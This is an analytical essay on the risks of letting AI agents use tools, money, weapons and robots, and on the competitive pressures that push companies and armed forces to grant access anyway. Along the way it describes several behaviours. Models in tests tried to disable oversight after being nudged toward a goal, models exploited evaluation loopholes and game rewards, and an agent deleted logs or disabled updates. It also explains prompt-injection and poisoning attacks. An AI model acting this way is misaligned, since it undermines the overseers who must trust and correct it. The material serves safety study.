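# Giving AI systems access to the internet, money, weapons and robots: the warnings and the incentives against them

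## What it means to give an AI system access

An AI system has access to something outside itself, such as a website, bank account, weapon or robot, when it has both the technical ability and the permission to act on it. In the first years that the public used language models (programs trained on large amounts of writing to continue a text), access was rarely an issue because people used them as chatbots, which answer and then stop. Since about 2024, developers have also sold the same kind of model as an agent, which uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. Many AI researchers advise against letting such systems use the internet, spend money, control weapons or operate robots without human supervision, but companies and armed forces have widened access anyway. Their disagreement depends on a few terms that people use loosely.

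### From text to action

A language model takes in text and produces text. If someone asks a bare model to buy a train ticket, it can only write about buying one or give directions for a person to follow. To act, it needs an ordinary program, which developers call a harness, to connect it to the rest of the world. The harness adds a list of tools to the model's input and describes what each one does, such as opening a web page, clicking a button or sending an email. When the model's output contains a correctly formatted request that names a tool and gives the details, the harness runs that tool, adds the result to the text so far and calls the model again. This repeats until the model produces a final answer, asks the user something, or hits a limit the developer has set, such as a maximum number of rounds.

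The programmer Simon Willison prefers to define an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". *Building effective agents*, a 2024 guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, distinguishes agents from workflows. In a workflow, a programmer fixes the order of the steps in advance, while in an agent the model's output determines the next step. A ticket-booking workflow breaks when the railway redesigns its website. An agent may find the new button, but it may also click one that nobody had considered.

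*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks AI systems by how much of the program the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's text only appears on a screen. At the second, its output selects between two branches that a programmer wrote. At the third, it determines which tool runs and with what settings, and at the fourth, it also determines whether the program goes on to another step. At the highest level, the model writes new code and the system executes it.

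Because the harness carries out the actions, access depends on the software and accounts around a model rather than on the model itself. An operator can remove the email tool in a minute without retraining anything, and a model that is harmless in one product may be able to delete a company's files in another. Individual tools also differ greatly in how much they let an agent do. Willison points out that a tool that runs any command in a computer's shell, the text window programmers use to operate it, lets an agent do everything its user could do there.

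### One train ticket, four permissions

Suppose a user types a request for the cheapest train from Lyon to Paris on Friday morning.

The first kind of access is reading. The model's output requests the railway's timetable page, and the harness fetches it and returns the text or a screenshot. The harness needs a network connection and permission to visit the site. In a guide that Willison (2025) summarises, the engineer Chip Huyen separates read-only tools like this one from tools that change something. Some developers withhold even read access by default. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) reports that OpenAI runs its programming agent Codex with the network switched off unless someone enables it.

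Even reading a web page can be risky for an AI agent, because the page's text enters the same stream as the user's request. An attacker can exploit this through prompt injection, which means placing text in a web page, message or file that the agent mistakes for an instruction and obeys. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) gives the example of an email that tells an agent to ignore its previous instructions and forward the last ten messages in the inbox to a stranger. White text on a white travel page could also tell an agent buying a ticket to book first class.

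Next the agent fills in a form with the passenger's name, the date and perhaps a railcard number. For this it needs a tool that can write as well as read. It also needs to be allowed to give personal details to a third party, which people rarely think of as a permission. A wrong date is easy to correct until the agent submits the form. After that, the railway keeps the details it was given.

An agent with the password to a user's railway account can do whatever the user can do there, such as cancel next week's trip, change the contact address or read years of travel history. The railway cannot easily tell the agent from the user. Casper and Mindermann describe an alternative from the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online identity, in which the agent has its own credential showing whom it acts for and what it may do. Current practice is some way behind this. In *The 2025 AI Agent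 Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 widely used agents and found six that look to websites much like a person using an ordinary Chrome browser.

To pay for something, an AI agent needs authority to spend money, through a card stored in the browser, a digital wallet or a company account. If it buys a train ticket, the user cannot undo the purchase without the railway's cooperation. Products handled payment differently at the end of 2025, according to Staufer and colleagues, who relied on public documents and did not test the agents' behaviour. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent asked for the user's approval at checkout. Comet, a browser from Perplexity with a built-in agent, carried on by itself once the user had started it.

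So one sentence from the user calls for four grants of access, and the user can make some without the others. A cautious user can let the agent read and fill in the form, then log in and pay themselves. In Anthropic's own apps, users can set an action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". Such settings follow the security principle of least privilege, which holds that an agent should have only the access its current task requires and lose it when the task changes. Casper and Mindermann count this principle among the clearest points of agreement between governments and developers.

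### Internet, money, weapons, robots

A chatbot can do harm, but usually only after a person acts on its output by running malicious code or following bad advice. Staufer and colleagues note that an agent can cause harm directly. How much harm it can do depends on what its tools connect to.

Internet access lets a system change things on computers that belong to other people. It can send messages, open accounts, publish, download and run software, or probe a site for weaknesses. It can do these things thousands of times while its user is asleep.

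Access to money lets a system commit its owner to purchases and pay for what it cannot make itself, including computing power and human labour. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), which six cyber security agencies from five countries wrote together, describes an ordinary hypothetical case. To save time, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses and gains the agent's privileges. The attacker can then alter contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because they attribute these actions to a trusted agent.

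With weapons, the tool is a sensor, a munition or the system that assigns targets. Access ranges from software that ranks possible targets for an officer to autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Governments still dispute the exact definition of an autonomous weapon. None of this requires a language model. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, refers only to sensors and computer algorithms that identify and engage a target.

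A robot turns an AI system's output into physical movement. Developers have begun to build language models into robots, where a bad output can make the robot drop a load or hit a person. No one can undo an injury the way a company can restore a deleted file from a backup.

The four kinds of access overlap. For example, an agent with a browser logged in to a shop account that has a saved card can spend money, even if nobody meant to let it.

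### Ability, permission and supervision

What an AI system can do, what its operators permit and who checks it are separate questions, but public debate tends to confuse them. A model that can break into a server but runs on a machine with no network connection has the capability but no access. If its developers connect the machine for a test and forbid the system to touch anything outside the test, it can technically reach outside servers but isn't permitted to. If it reaches one anyway, it has breached its limits, which calls for a different remedy from a decision to grant access that somebody later regrets.

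Permissions can also be soft or hard. A line in an agent's instructions that forbids purchases over 100 euros works only if the model complies, while a payment card with a 100-euro limit works regardless. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners illustrate the difference with an agent that installs security patches and has write access to the whole file system. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow this, although the insider had no authority to order the deletion.

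Three terms describe how closely people supervise an AI system's actions. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each consequential action before it happens, as when ChatGPT Agent pauses at checkout. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) explains that the US military uses this phrase for weapons whose operators can monitor an attack and halt it. A system is unsupervised when nobody reviews its actions in time to stop them, even if someone reads the log later. Staufer and colleagues found six business products whose agents often start work when an email arrives or a database changes, with no human involvement while the task runs.

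The Pentagon calls an unsupervised weapon "human out of the loop". According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the Pentagon's directive classifies weapons mainly by the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets rather than by how advanced they are, so even a crude weapon may be autonomous. The classification then depends largely on which action counts as the consequential one. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2019) classifies certain "fire and forget" missiles as "human in the loop" because a person selected the target, even though the missiles need nobody after launch.

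These labels describe the arrangement, whether or not the person in it is paying attention. Casper and Mindermann report that Anthropic and Perplexity have both warned the US government of approval fatigue, in which users who see prompt after prompt start to approve without looking. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, can instead show its whole plan for approval at the start, and the user can still interrupt it afterward. This puts the user in the loop when approving the plan and on the loop while the agent carries it out.

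### Misalignment

An agent can do something nobody wanted even without an attacker. Misalignment is a system's pursuit of aims that its developers or users did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as quoted by the security managers' association ASIS International, uses a wider definition that includes conflict with society's intentions. "Aims" is shorthand in both definitions. Staufer and colleagues similarly use words like "pursue" and "choose" to describe computation, without implying human-like intention.

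The cyber agencies give the example of an agent told to maximise the time a system stays online. It disables security updates because they require a restart, which meets the target exactly as written. Similarly, an agent told to buy the cheapest ticket could book a child's fare for an adult.

Prompt injection differs from misalignment in that an outsider plants the unwanted instruction, and a system with ordinary aims may still carry it out. Developers try to reduce misalignment through training and clearer objectives, whereas against injection they filter inputs, watch for known attacks and limit the tools the system can use. Anthropic acknowledges that its defences against injection, even combined, do not guarantee protection, and it asks customers to think about what access they grant. That advice also applies to misalignment, since in either case an agent without a payment tool will have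 a hard time emptying an account unless it finds a way around its limits.

### Who advises restraint

The advice comes from people in several professions, who do not all recommend the same limits. Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, which they define as systems that can write and execute their own code beyond predefined constraints, but they accept semi-autonomous ones. A programming agent with an unrestricted shell and no approval prompts already comes close to their definition of full autonomy.

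*AI Agents with More Autonomy Than Chatbots Are Coming*, a Scientific American article written shortly before OpenAI released its first web-browsing agent in early 2025, presents three experts' views on AI agents. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal and a pioneer of neural networks, asks developers to scale up powerful systems slowly and put safety before commercial interests. Gillian Hadfield, who studies AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, worries about finance in particular, because nobody has yet fitted agents into the rules that keep markets in order. Silvio Savarese, chief scientist for AI research at Salesforce, which sells agents, would limit them to menial, repetitive and clearly defined tasks.

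The six cyber agencies, including the US National Security Agency, tell organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access. Humanitarian bodies such as the International Committee of the Red Cross focus on weapons and ask for binding international law. Military specialists mostly work under looser rules. US policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon's directive calls for realistic testing of the ones it covers.

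Casper and Mindermann led a document with more than 100 contributors, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind who contributed in a personal capacity. Under its approach, a person approves an agent's risky steps at first, and the approval requirement loosens as the agent proves reliable. Mitchell and colleagues would not let an agent earn full autonomy this way, however good its record.

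## Why experts advise against unsupervised access

Experts who want limits on unsupervised access disagree about how strict the limits should be, but they give five main reasons for them. AI agents make mistakes, and even a low error rate adds up over many actions. Outsiders can take over an agent. A misaligned system can use money, computers and contacts whatever its aim. Agents act faster than people can review their actions. Organisations come to depend on agents, which makes it expensive to take access away. The evidence is much better for some of these reasons than for others, and human approval helps more with some of the problems than with others.

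### Small error rates and many actions

Language models sometimes produce false statements that look correct. A person reading a chatbot's answer may notice the error, but an agent's harness acts on the output straight away. A wrong fact can then lead the agent to use the wrong tool, and later steps build on whatever that tool did. Mitchell and colleagues call these cascading errors. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects a mistake will complete a 50-step task without error only about 60% of the time (0.99^50 ≈ 0.6). Real agents do catch some of their own mistakes. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that over 100 experts helped to produce, found that leading systems still struggled to recover from basic errors in longer workflows.

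Most mistakes by AI agents are harmless, so this example, which uses invented figures, counts only the harmful ones. A company runs 1,000 agents, each agent takes 1,000 actions a day, and one action in 10,000 does harm. That makes 100 harmful actions a day out of a million. A reviewer who catches 95% of these misses five a day, or about 1,800 a year.

The risk is harder to see for someone who owns a single agent. At the same rate, if 1,000 people each ran one, about half would go a week without any harm and could reasonably conclude that their agent was safe.

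The review in this example would also take about 350 people, because checking a million actions a day at ten seconds each takes about 2,800 hours. If the reviewers wrongly flag just 1% of the harmless actions, they raise about 10,000 false alarms a day alongside 95 real catches. Staff who see about a hundred false alarms for every real one will be tempted to approve actions without checking them properly.

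The sum treats all harmful actions as equal, which they aren't. A hundred misspelt names on invoices take somebody an afternoon to correct, while one payment to a thief may cost more than the agents save in a year. The sum also leaves out whether anyone can reverse the harm. A reviewer who finds a wrong calendar entry the next morning can still fix it, but can't undo an injury. An operator making a real decision would have to do the sum separately for each kind of action, and would probably assign most of the reviewers to the few kinds that cause serious and permanent harm.

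An average also hides clustering. If all 1,000 agents run on the same model, a change to one popular website can cause errors in all of them within the hour. A fleet that does no harm for 99 days and takes 10,000 harmful actions on the hundredth still averages 100 a day. Reviewers' errors can also cluster. A second reviewer who catches 95% of what the first one missed would cut the remaining five harmful actions a day to about one every four days. But if both reviewers are copies of one AI model, the second may miss exactly what the first missed, leaving all five. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), a conceptual study of how safeguards against AI could fail, argues more generally that approval checks that share a model, a data source or a mistaken assumption may fail together, so an operator learns little from counting them.

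This reason for restraint will weaken as better models make errors less often, though perhaps not quickly. If errors become ten times rarer while companies run ten times as many agents, the number of harmful actions stays the same.

### Hijacking by outsiders

All of this assumes that errors occur by chance, but an attacker can cause them deliberately. If one web page in 10,000 confuses an agent, an attacker who finds that page can copy it and put it wherever agents are likely to read it. A low error rate in ordinary use is therefore a poor guide to how an agent will behave under a prompt injection attack.

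Mitchell and colleagues describe how a hijacked agent can send confidential information to an attacker, who uses it to harm the victim's finances or reputation and to pick the next victims. Because the agent's activity looks like its user's, it may not set off the alarms that an unfamiliar program would.

An attacker can also tamper with an AI system during training. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) cites research from 2017 and 2018 in which altered training examples, sometimes fewer than 50, made a neural network misbehave on inputs the attacker chose. The network's overall performance stayed the same, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the tampering. These experiments predate today's language models, and they show that the attack is possible, not that it is common.

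Companies use ordinary software despite break-ins, and programmers can usually patch its known flaws. By contrast, even Anthropic does not claim that its combined defences guarantee protection against injection. Human approval helps only if the approver can see that something is wrong, and a skilled attacker will make the request look routine. Limits on access work better. If a developer blocks an agent from contacting strangers, a hijacked agent has nowhere to send what it has read. Mitchell and colleagues note that this protection is weaker for an agent that writes and runs new code, because the code may open a route the developer did not foresee.

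This is probably the best supported of the five reasons. It applies to agents already on sale and doesn't depend on assumptions about the goals or behavior of future systems.

### Why money and computers suit almost any aim

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) gives two reasons why well-meaning developers may end up with a misaligned system. The reward signal they use in training usually fails to capture everything they want, and the training data never covers every situation the system will meet later. Researchers at OpenAI ran into the first problem in 2016, when they trained a program to play a boat racing game that also gave points for hitting targets. The program learnt to circle in one spot and hit the same three targets over and over. Its boat crashed into others, caught fire and never finished the race, but the program scored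 higher than it would have by racing.

A bad aim in a boat game is funny because the program can't affect anything outside the game. Experts worry about access because they also think certain means are useful for nearly every aim. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a machine told to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if someone switches it off, so staying on helps with the task even though nobody told it to survive.

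A small calculation shows why this does not depend on the particular aim. Suppose a program can go left, which leads only to shutdown, or right, to a junction from which it can reach any of three other outcomes. Nobody knows the program's aim, so each of the four outcomes is equally likely to score highest. Going right is therefore the best move in three cases out of four. Money, computing power and contacts are like the right-hand path because they increase the number of outcomes a system can bring about. For this reason, Bengio and colleagues expect in the 2024 paper that a capable system with an undesirable goal might acquire money, win people's trust, influence decision-makers or copy itself to other servers.

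Turner and colleagues proved results of this general kind in 2021 for certain formal models of decision-making. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that the proofs concern the best possible strategies, and training may not produce a system that follows one. The proofs also don't imply that every capable system will seek power. In 2024 tests by Meinke and colleagues, which Adewumi and colleagues cite, leading models tried to disable oversight controls after the testers had strongly nudged them to pursue a goal. The tests don't show how often models would do this in ordinary work, although test agents did reach outside systems in 2026.

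Testing before release may not settle the question either. Bengio, Clare and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A developer therefore cannot be sure that a model that behaves well in a test will also behave well after release.

This is the most disputed of the five reasons, and the most serious if it is right. Unlike better training, limits on access protect against an AI's hidden bad aim even if no one has identified it.

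### Speed

The million actions a day in the earlier calculation is about 12 a second. If a person watching the fleet takes one minute to notice a problem and stop it, the fleet will take about 700 more actions in that minute.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. To stay in control, a person must repeatedly sense what is going on, decide what to do and intervene, and they lose control if any of these steps comes too late. On this account, people can lose control whenever a system causes disruption faster than they can react, even if it is not very intelligent and does not take control itself. The definition is very broad, and Chin and colleagues accept that people have long been able to lose control in this sense. But the point about reaction time applies to any operator who supervises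 agents from a dashboard.

But a human supervisor's slowness is a problem only if the supervisor is the only safeguard. Automatic limits, such as a spending cap, an hour's hold on every payment or a maximum of ten emails per minute, work as fast as the agent does. Sienicki and Sienicki note that such limits can interrupt an activity before anybody understands what caused it. The agent's speed is therefore a reason not to rely solely on a human on the loop for quick and irreversible actions, but a much weaker objection to an agent with firm limits, although the operator then loses some of the speed that made the agent attractive.

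### Dependence

In the 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues observe that AI systems will not need to scheme for influence if people hand it to them. Suppose a company lets an agent pay its suppliers. In the first month, the old accounts team checks everything and could take over within a day. Two years later, most of that team has left, suppliers expect payment within hours, and nobody remembers how to handle the difficult cases. The managers can still switch the agent off, but then the company stops paying its bills. Sienicki and Sienicki describe the same position in essential services, where an organisation may keep the authority to shut a system down but have no acceptable way to carry on without it.

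Reliability can make this worse because, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, people are more likely to trust a system wrongly if it is right most of the time. Adewumi and colleagues cite a 2023 study that linked AI use among students to weaker critical thinking and lazier decisions. Students doing homework may not be a good guide to accountants, but if something similar happens at work, a company would lose people who can judge the agent's output as well as people who can do the job.

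Organisations already depend on electricity and payroll software, and few people think they should give those up. None of the texts measures what it costs a company to withdraw an agent's access, so this reason rests mostly on analogy and common sense. As remedies, Sienicki and Sienicki recommend preparing independent backups, replacement capacity and procedures for working in a degraded state before a crisis. These cost money even in years when nothing goes wrong. A company that skips them may find that it cannot afford to withdraw an agent's access when its first serious incident requires it.

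### How far the recommendations go

The texts vary a good deal in what they recommend. The 2024 paper by Bengio and colleagues recommends that governments be ready to restrict the autonomy of AI systems in key roles in society, require access controls, license development and halt it if necessary, until adequate protections exist. These measures are for exceptionally capable future systems, such as ones that could get around human control, so they would not stop a shop from selling through an AI agent today. For the most powerful systems generally, the paper recommends that developers carry the burden of proof by submitting a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system keeps risks within acceptable limits. The paper's reason is that tests can reveal a dangerous capability but cannot rule one out.

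Mitchell and colleagues oppose fully autonomous agents, whatever their purpose. They also ask for reliable override systems and for methods to verify that an agent stays within its limits. To reach their position, they collected statements about agents from research, product marketing, surveys and news, and sorted the benefits and risks under 14 values, such as privacy and safety. This method can show that a harm is plausible, but not how often it happens.

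Adewumi and colleagues also use the phrase "fully autonomous", but they mean a system that can develop its own objectives and that nobody responsibly oversees. They reject any expiry date for their position because some of their arguments do not depend on the state of the technology. Part of their evidence is a count of AI incidents in the international press, compiled by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. The count stayed below 100 for about seven years and climbed above 600 from February 2023. ChatGPT had appeared a few months earlier, so more people were using AI and more journalists were writing about it. This makes the count weak evidence of the risk per use. It also stops in January 2024, before agents were common.

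The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a dilemma for governments, which may entrench rules that don't work if they act early, or leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence. The report makes no policy recommendations, so people who cite it in favour of a ban on agents are adding their own conclusion.

Sienicki and Sienicki draw the most useful distinction, between limits on autonomy and limits on access. Autonomy here means how far a system can choose and carry out steps without a person stepping in. An agent that works for a week on a sealed computer and then hands over a report has a lot of autonomy and very little access. A system that prepares large bank transfers for an officer to sign has little autonomy and a lot of access. The agent could be quite safe, while the bank system could be dangerous if the officer signs without reading. The scale that Mitchell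 and colleagues propose misses this distinction. It places a program that writes and runs code on the sealed computer at the top level and an agent with a company's bank details and a fixed set of tools lower, even though Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent connected to a bank account could drain it.

The two kinds of limit also fail in different ways. A limit on autonomy depends on the people who give approval, while a limit on access depends on someone finding every channel, including indirect ones, and keeping them closed as the agent's job grows. Sienicki and Sienicki would therefore use both. As the possible consequences increase, they would demand stronger authorisation from checks that share fewer weaknesses. They add that an operator has to take into account the harm that delay can cause.

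### Objections and replies

One objection is that society already knows how to handle dangerous technology. Aviation, medicine, finance and nuclear energy all developed standards, regulators and professional habits, so ordinary permissions and audits should be enough for AI agents too. Sienicki and Sienicki agree that this record is a good reason to doubt predictions of catastrophe, but they reply that it shows only that institutions can adapt, which may not happen in time. Institutions can get better every year and still fall behind if the systems they oversee improve faster. Much of the disagreement is about timing, since most of what the cautious texts recommend is also permissions and audits. Bengio and colleagues want these in place before powerful systems get wide access, whereas someone who trusts institutions to adapt can accept that some rules will follow the first accidents.

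Other critics doubt that human approval is worth much, given approval fatigue. Sienicki and Sienicki largely concede this, saying that routine approval without real scrutiny offers little protection and that reviewers need enough information, competence and time, and a practical ability to refuse. The objection weakens the case made by Adewumi and colleagues, who rely on "responsible human oversight" but leave its form to developers and other stakeholders in each field. A developer under pressure could meet that requirement by simply adding an approval button. The objection has less force against limits on access, which do not depend on anyone's attention. A company can also ask for approval less often. If only one action in a hundred needs it, the 1,000 agents in the earlier sum produce 10,000 requests a day, which four people could check at ten seconds each. Reviewers would then miss any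 harm in the other 990,000 actions, so this works only if the company has correctly identified the actions that matter.

Removing an AI system's tools does not remove all risk, because even a chatbot without tools can affect the world through people who follow its advice. Sienicki and Sienicki count the people who act on a system's output as one of its channels of influence. Removing tools can still help, because a person who has to carry out the action may hesitate, ask a colleague or be slow, and each of these gives a mistake some chance of being noticed. This protection is weakest where people have stopped checking the system's output, so dependence weakens limits on access as well as human review.

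Adewumi and colleagues say that most developers already try to build systems whose goals match people's, but that their training methods bring problems of their own. They cite research by Bai and colleagues, who found that training a model to be helpful partly conflicts with training it to be harmless. Better training would reduce the danger from misalignment and might reduce errors, but it would not by itself stop an outsider who has stolen an agent's password.

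The last objection is that restricting agents deprives people of their benefits. Mitchell and colleagues list benefits that can grow with autonomy. An agent could guide a blind person through a busy staircase, and robots could defuse bombs or remove poisons so that nobody has to go near them. Supporters of full autonomy go further and believe that human involvement slows progress for everyone. Adewumi and colleagues reply that removing people would leave them redundant and without a sense of their own value. This reply is weak because it doesn't address the delay, which may matter more to a patient waiting for a new drug than whether researchers feel valued.

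Mitchell and colleagues have a better reply. They found no clear benefit that only a fully autonomous agent could provide, and they think semi-autonomous systems offer a better balance of benefit and risk. For example, an operator can steer a bomb disposal robot from a safe distance and keep most of the benefit of using a robot. This reply is less convincing for tasks that are automated only to save time. The 350 reviewers in the earlier calculation would cost far more than many companies would pay. A company that doesn't hire them keeps the savings, while some of the harm may fall on people who never agreed to the arrangement. In early 2025, Mitchell and colleagues reported that technology companies had refrained from releasing agents that make purchases on their own, but Perplexity had released Comet by the end of that year.

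## Why companies and armed forces grant access anyway

A company that lets its agents buy things, as Perplexity did with Comet, may still agree with the warnings. It gains customers if it widens access first and loses them if a competitor does, and other people bear part of the harm from any accident. Armed forces face similar pressure, but their competitor may be an enemy in a war.

### Two firms that would both prefer restraint

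As an example with invented figures, two firms sell similar AI agents in a market worth 100. If both restrict what their agents can reach, each earns 50. If only one grants wide access, its product is more useful, so it earns 70 and its rival earns 30. If both grant wide access, neither product has an advantage and each earns 50 again. Each grant also costs both firms an expected 10 in accident losses, because an accident with one company's agent puts customers off agents in general.

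If the rival restricts access, the firm earns 50 by restricting it too and 60 by granting it (70 minus 10). If the rival grants access, the firm earns 20 by restricting it (30 minus 10) and 30 by granting it (50 minus 20). Granting access earns the firm 10 more in both cases, so both firms grant it, and each earns 30 instead of the 50 it would have earned if both had restricted access. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither firm has misjudged the danger, so a better warning about accidents would not change what either does.

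A different rule about who pays for the harm can change this. Suppose each grant also causes an expected loss of 5 to outsiders, such as people whose data leaks, and the law makes the granting firm bear all three losses: its own 10, its rival's 10 and the outsiders' 5.

| What one firm earns | Rival restricts | Rival grants |
|---|---|---|
| Each firm bears its own losses: restrict | 50 | 20 |
| Each firm bears its own losses: grant | 60 | 30 |
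| Granting firm pays for all harm: restrict | 50 | 30 |
| Granting firm pays for all harm: grant | 45 | 25 |

Each firm is now better off restricting access, whatever its rival does. Granting access adds 20 in sales whether or not the rival grants it too, so a firm will hold back only if granting access costs it more than 20. A law that made firms compensate outsiders but not each other would raise the cost to only 15, and firms would still grant access. Real liability rules would also have to deal with firms that go bankrupt and victims who cannot prove whose agent did the damage.

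The example assumes a market of fixed size. If wide access made agents useful enough to grow the market beyond 140, each firm would earn more than 50 even after its accident losses. If the market grew beyond 150, the gain would also cover the harm to outsiders. The example therefore shows only that competing firms may widen access whether or not it is worth the risk.

### Racing to the Precipice

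*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, presents a more general version. Written long before companies sold agents, it models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. "Safety" in the model means any precaution that slows a team down, which could include withholding access.

Each of n teams has a capability, a random number between 0 and µ with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project then succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, regardless of the losers' precautions.

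A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The parameter µ measures how much skill counts compared with risk-taking, so when µ is high, a team gains little by skipping precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing its own safety level alone. Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth se more than losing to an equally safe rival, so the team gains εse/µ. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won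 anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and the loss are equal when s = µ/(en).

If each team knows only its own capability x, weak teams take more risk than strong ones. If every team knows every team's capability, the only difference in capability that matters is the leader's lead over the runner-up, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile only while the leader's safety is above Δ/e, so the leader cuts its safety to that level and no further. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety of 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster.

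The table gives the results. To keep it short, k stands for en − e + 1, and safety never goes above 1.

| What teams know | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster when µ is low | Chance of disaster when µ is high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en), for µ < en | 0 |
| Own capability | x/k | 1 − nµ/((n+1)k), for µ < k | k^n/((n+1)µ^n) |
| Every team's capability | Δ/e | 1 − µ/(e(n+1)), for µ < e | 1 − µ/(e(n+1)) + (µ−e)^(n+1)/(e(n+1)µ^n) |

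With two teams, an enmity of 1 and µ = 2, the formulas give a 0% chance of disaster if teams know nobody's capability, 33% if they know only their own and 42% if they know everyone's. With five teams, the figures are 60%, 67% and 67%. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, they are 0%, 19% and 23%.

Lower enmity makes the race safer. More teams usually make it more dangerous, except when teams know only their own capability and µ is high. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom wins in a large field.

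Armstrong and colleagues were surprised by how information affects safety in their model. The safest condition is always the one in which no team knows any team's capability, including its own, because a team that cannot tell whether it is behind has no special reason to take risks. Knowing everyone's capability is usually worse than knowing only one's own, since even a strong leader skimps on safety if a rival is close. When both enmity and µ are low, however, full knowledge can be safer than private knowledge.

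This doesn't mean that companies should hide everything from one another. Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy also gets in the way of trust, and that teams which trust each other could agree to leave the equilibrium. In their model the dangerous information is about capability, so an inspector who confirmed that a rival was taking precautions, without revealing its progress, might bring most of the benefit of openness and little of the harm.

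The model explains why a close race is more dangerous than a lopsided one, but its percentages are not forecasts. It assumes that the race is decided once and has a single winner, whereas a company that sells shopping agents can fall behind one year and catch up the next. It also assumes that nobody learns from small accidents.

### What is different for armed forces

Military interest in autonomy comes from several pressures that call for different responses, though people often describe it only as an arms race.

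Of the reasons for granting access, speed is the easiest to defend. A ship's crew may have only seconds to shoot down an incoming missile, and a person who has to approve each shot may approve it too late. The crew cannot hold an interceptor for an hour, as a company can hold every payment to protect itself from a fast agent. The need for speed justifies automatic defence against incoming missiles, but not removing people from an attack that officers planned the day before.

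Lost radio links give armed forces another reason to let drones strike without human approval. An operator can approve a strike only while the signal gets through, so if an enemy jams it, a drone that needs approval can be lost without striking. Whichever side lets its drones carry on without the link will hit more targets.

Armed forces may also run short of personnel. If every drone needs its own pilot, they can fly only as many drones as they have trained pilots. Software that does the flying lets one soldier watch ten drones, but each gets about a tenth of the soldier's attention. The commander faces a choice like that of the company in the last section that would have needed 350 reviewers, but a commander who insists on a pilot for every drone may lose people as well as money.

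Officers can examine these three pressures by timing an interception, measuring how often links fail and counting their pilots. Fear of what a rival is doing in secret is harder to settle. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) consider a plan under which the major powers would halt AI development once tests revealed a hazardous capability, such as hacking or autonomous operation. They expect it to fail because armed forces want those capabilities. Nobody has a reliable way to verify such a halt, so each side would suspect the other of continuing and would continue itself. This can happen even between states that would both keep the agreement if each could see the other keeping it.

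Fear also makes officials willing to accept more risk. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and suggest that similar reasoning could lead a government to tolerate a chance of 10% or more of losing control of an AI system if the alternative is to fall behind. They contrast this with the first atomic bomb test, which some scientists feared might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable probability of that outcome at three in a million. On the scale that Armstrong and colleagues use in *Racing to the Precipice*, the slogan implies an enmity of 1 or more, where 1 is the most dangerous value they considered.

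Commercial and military races also intensify each other. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research showing that Chinese military analysts treated the success of AlphaGo, a program built by the private company Google DeepMind to play the board game Go, as a sign of American state power. Governments in turn put pressure on companies when they ask suppliers for wide access, as the Pentagon has done with its "any lawful use" term.

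### Self-reinforcing dependence

Hendrycks and colleagues describe how a whole economy could become too dependent on AI to switch it off, like the single company in the last section. In their scenario, AI systems start with emails and administrative work. Firms that use them make decisions faster, so competitors have to use AI too or fall behind. Business then moves at a pace that only AI can keep up with, so firms hand the next problem to AI as well. In time, AI systems run projects, then departments, then supply chains too large for any person to follow.

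Attempts at oversight don't stop this process, because managers who try to check the systems mostly find that they themselves are too slow, which seems like a reason to check less. The loss of skills that can trap a single company also spreads across the economy. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the same in defence, where a force without AI would be outmatched. Each step saves some time or money and seems sensible at the time, so companies and armed forces give up control without anyone ever deciding to.

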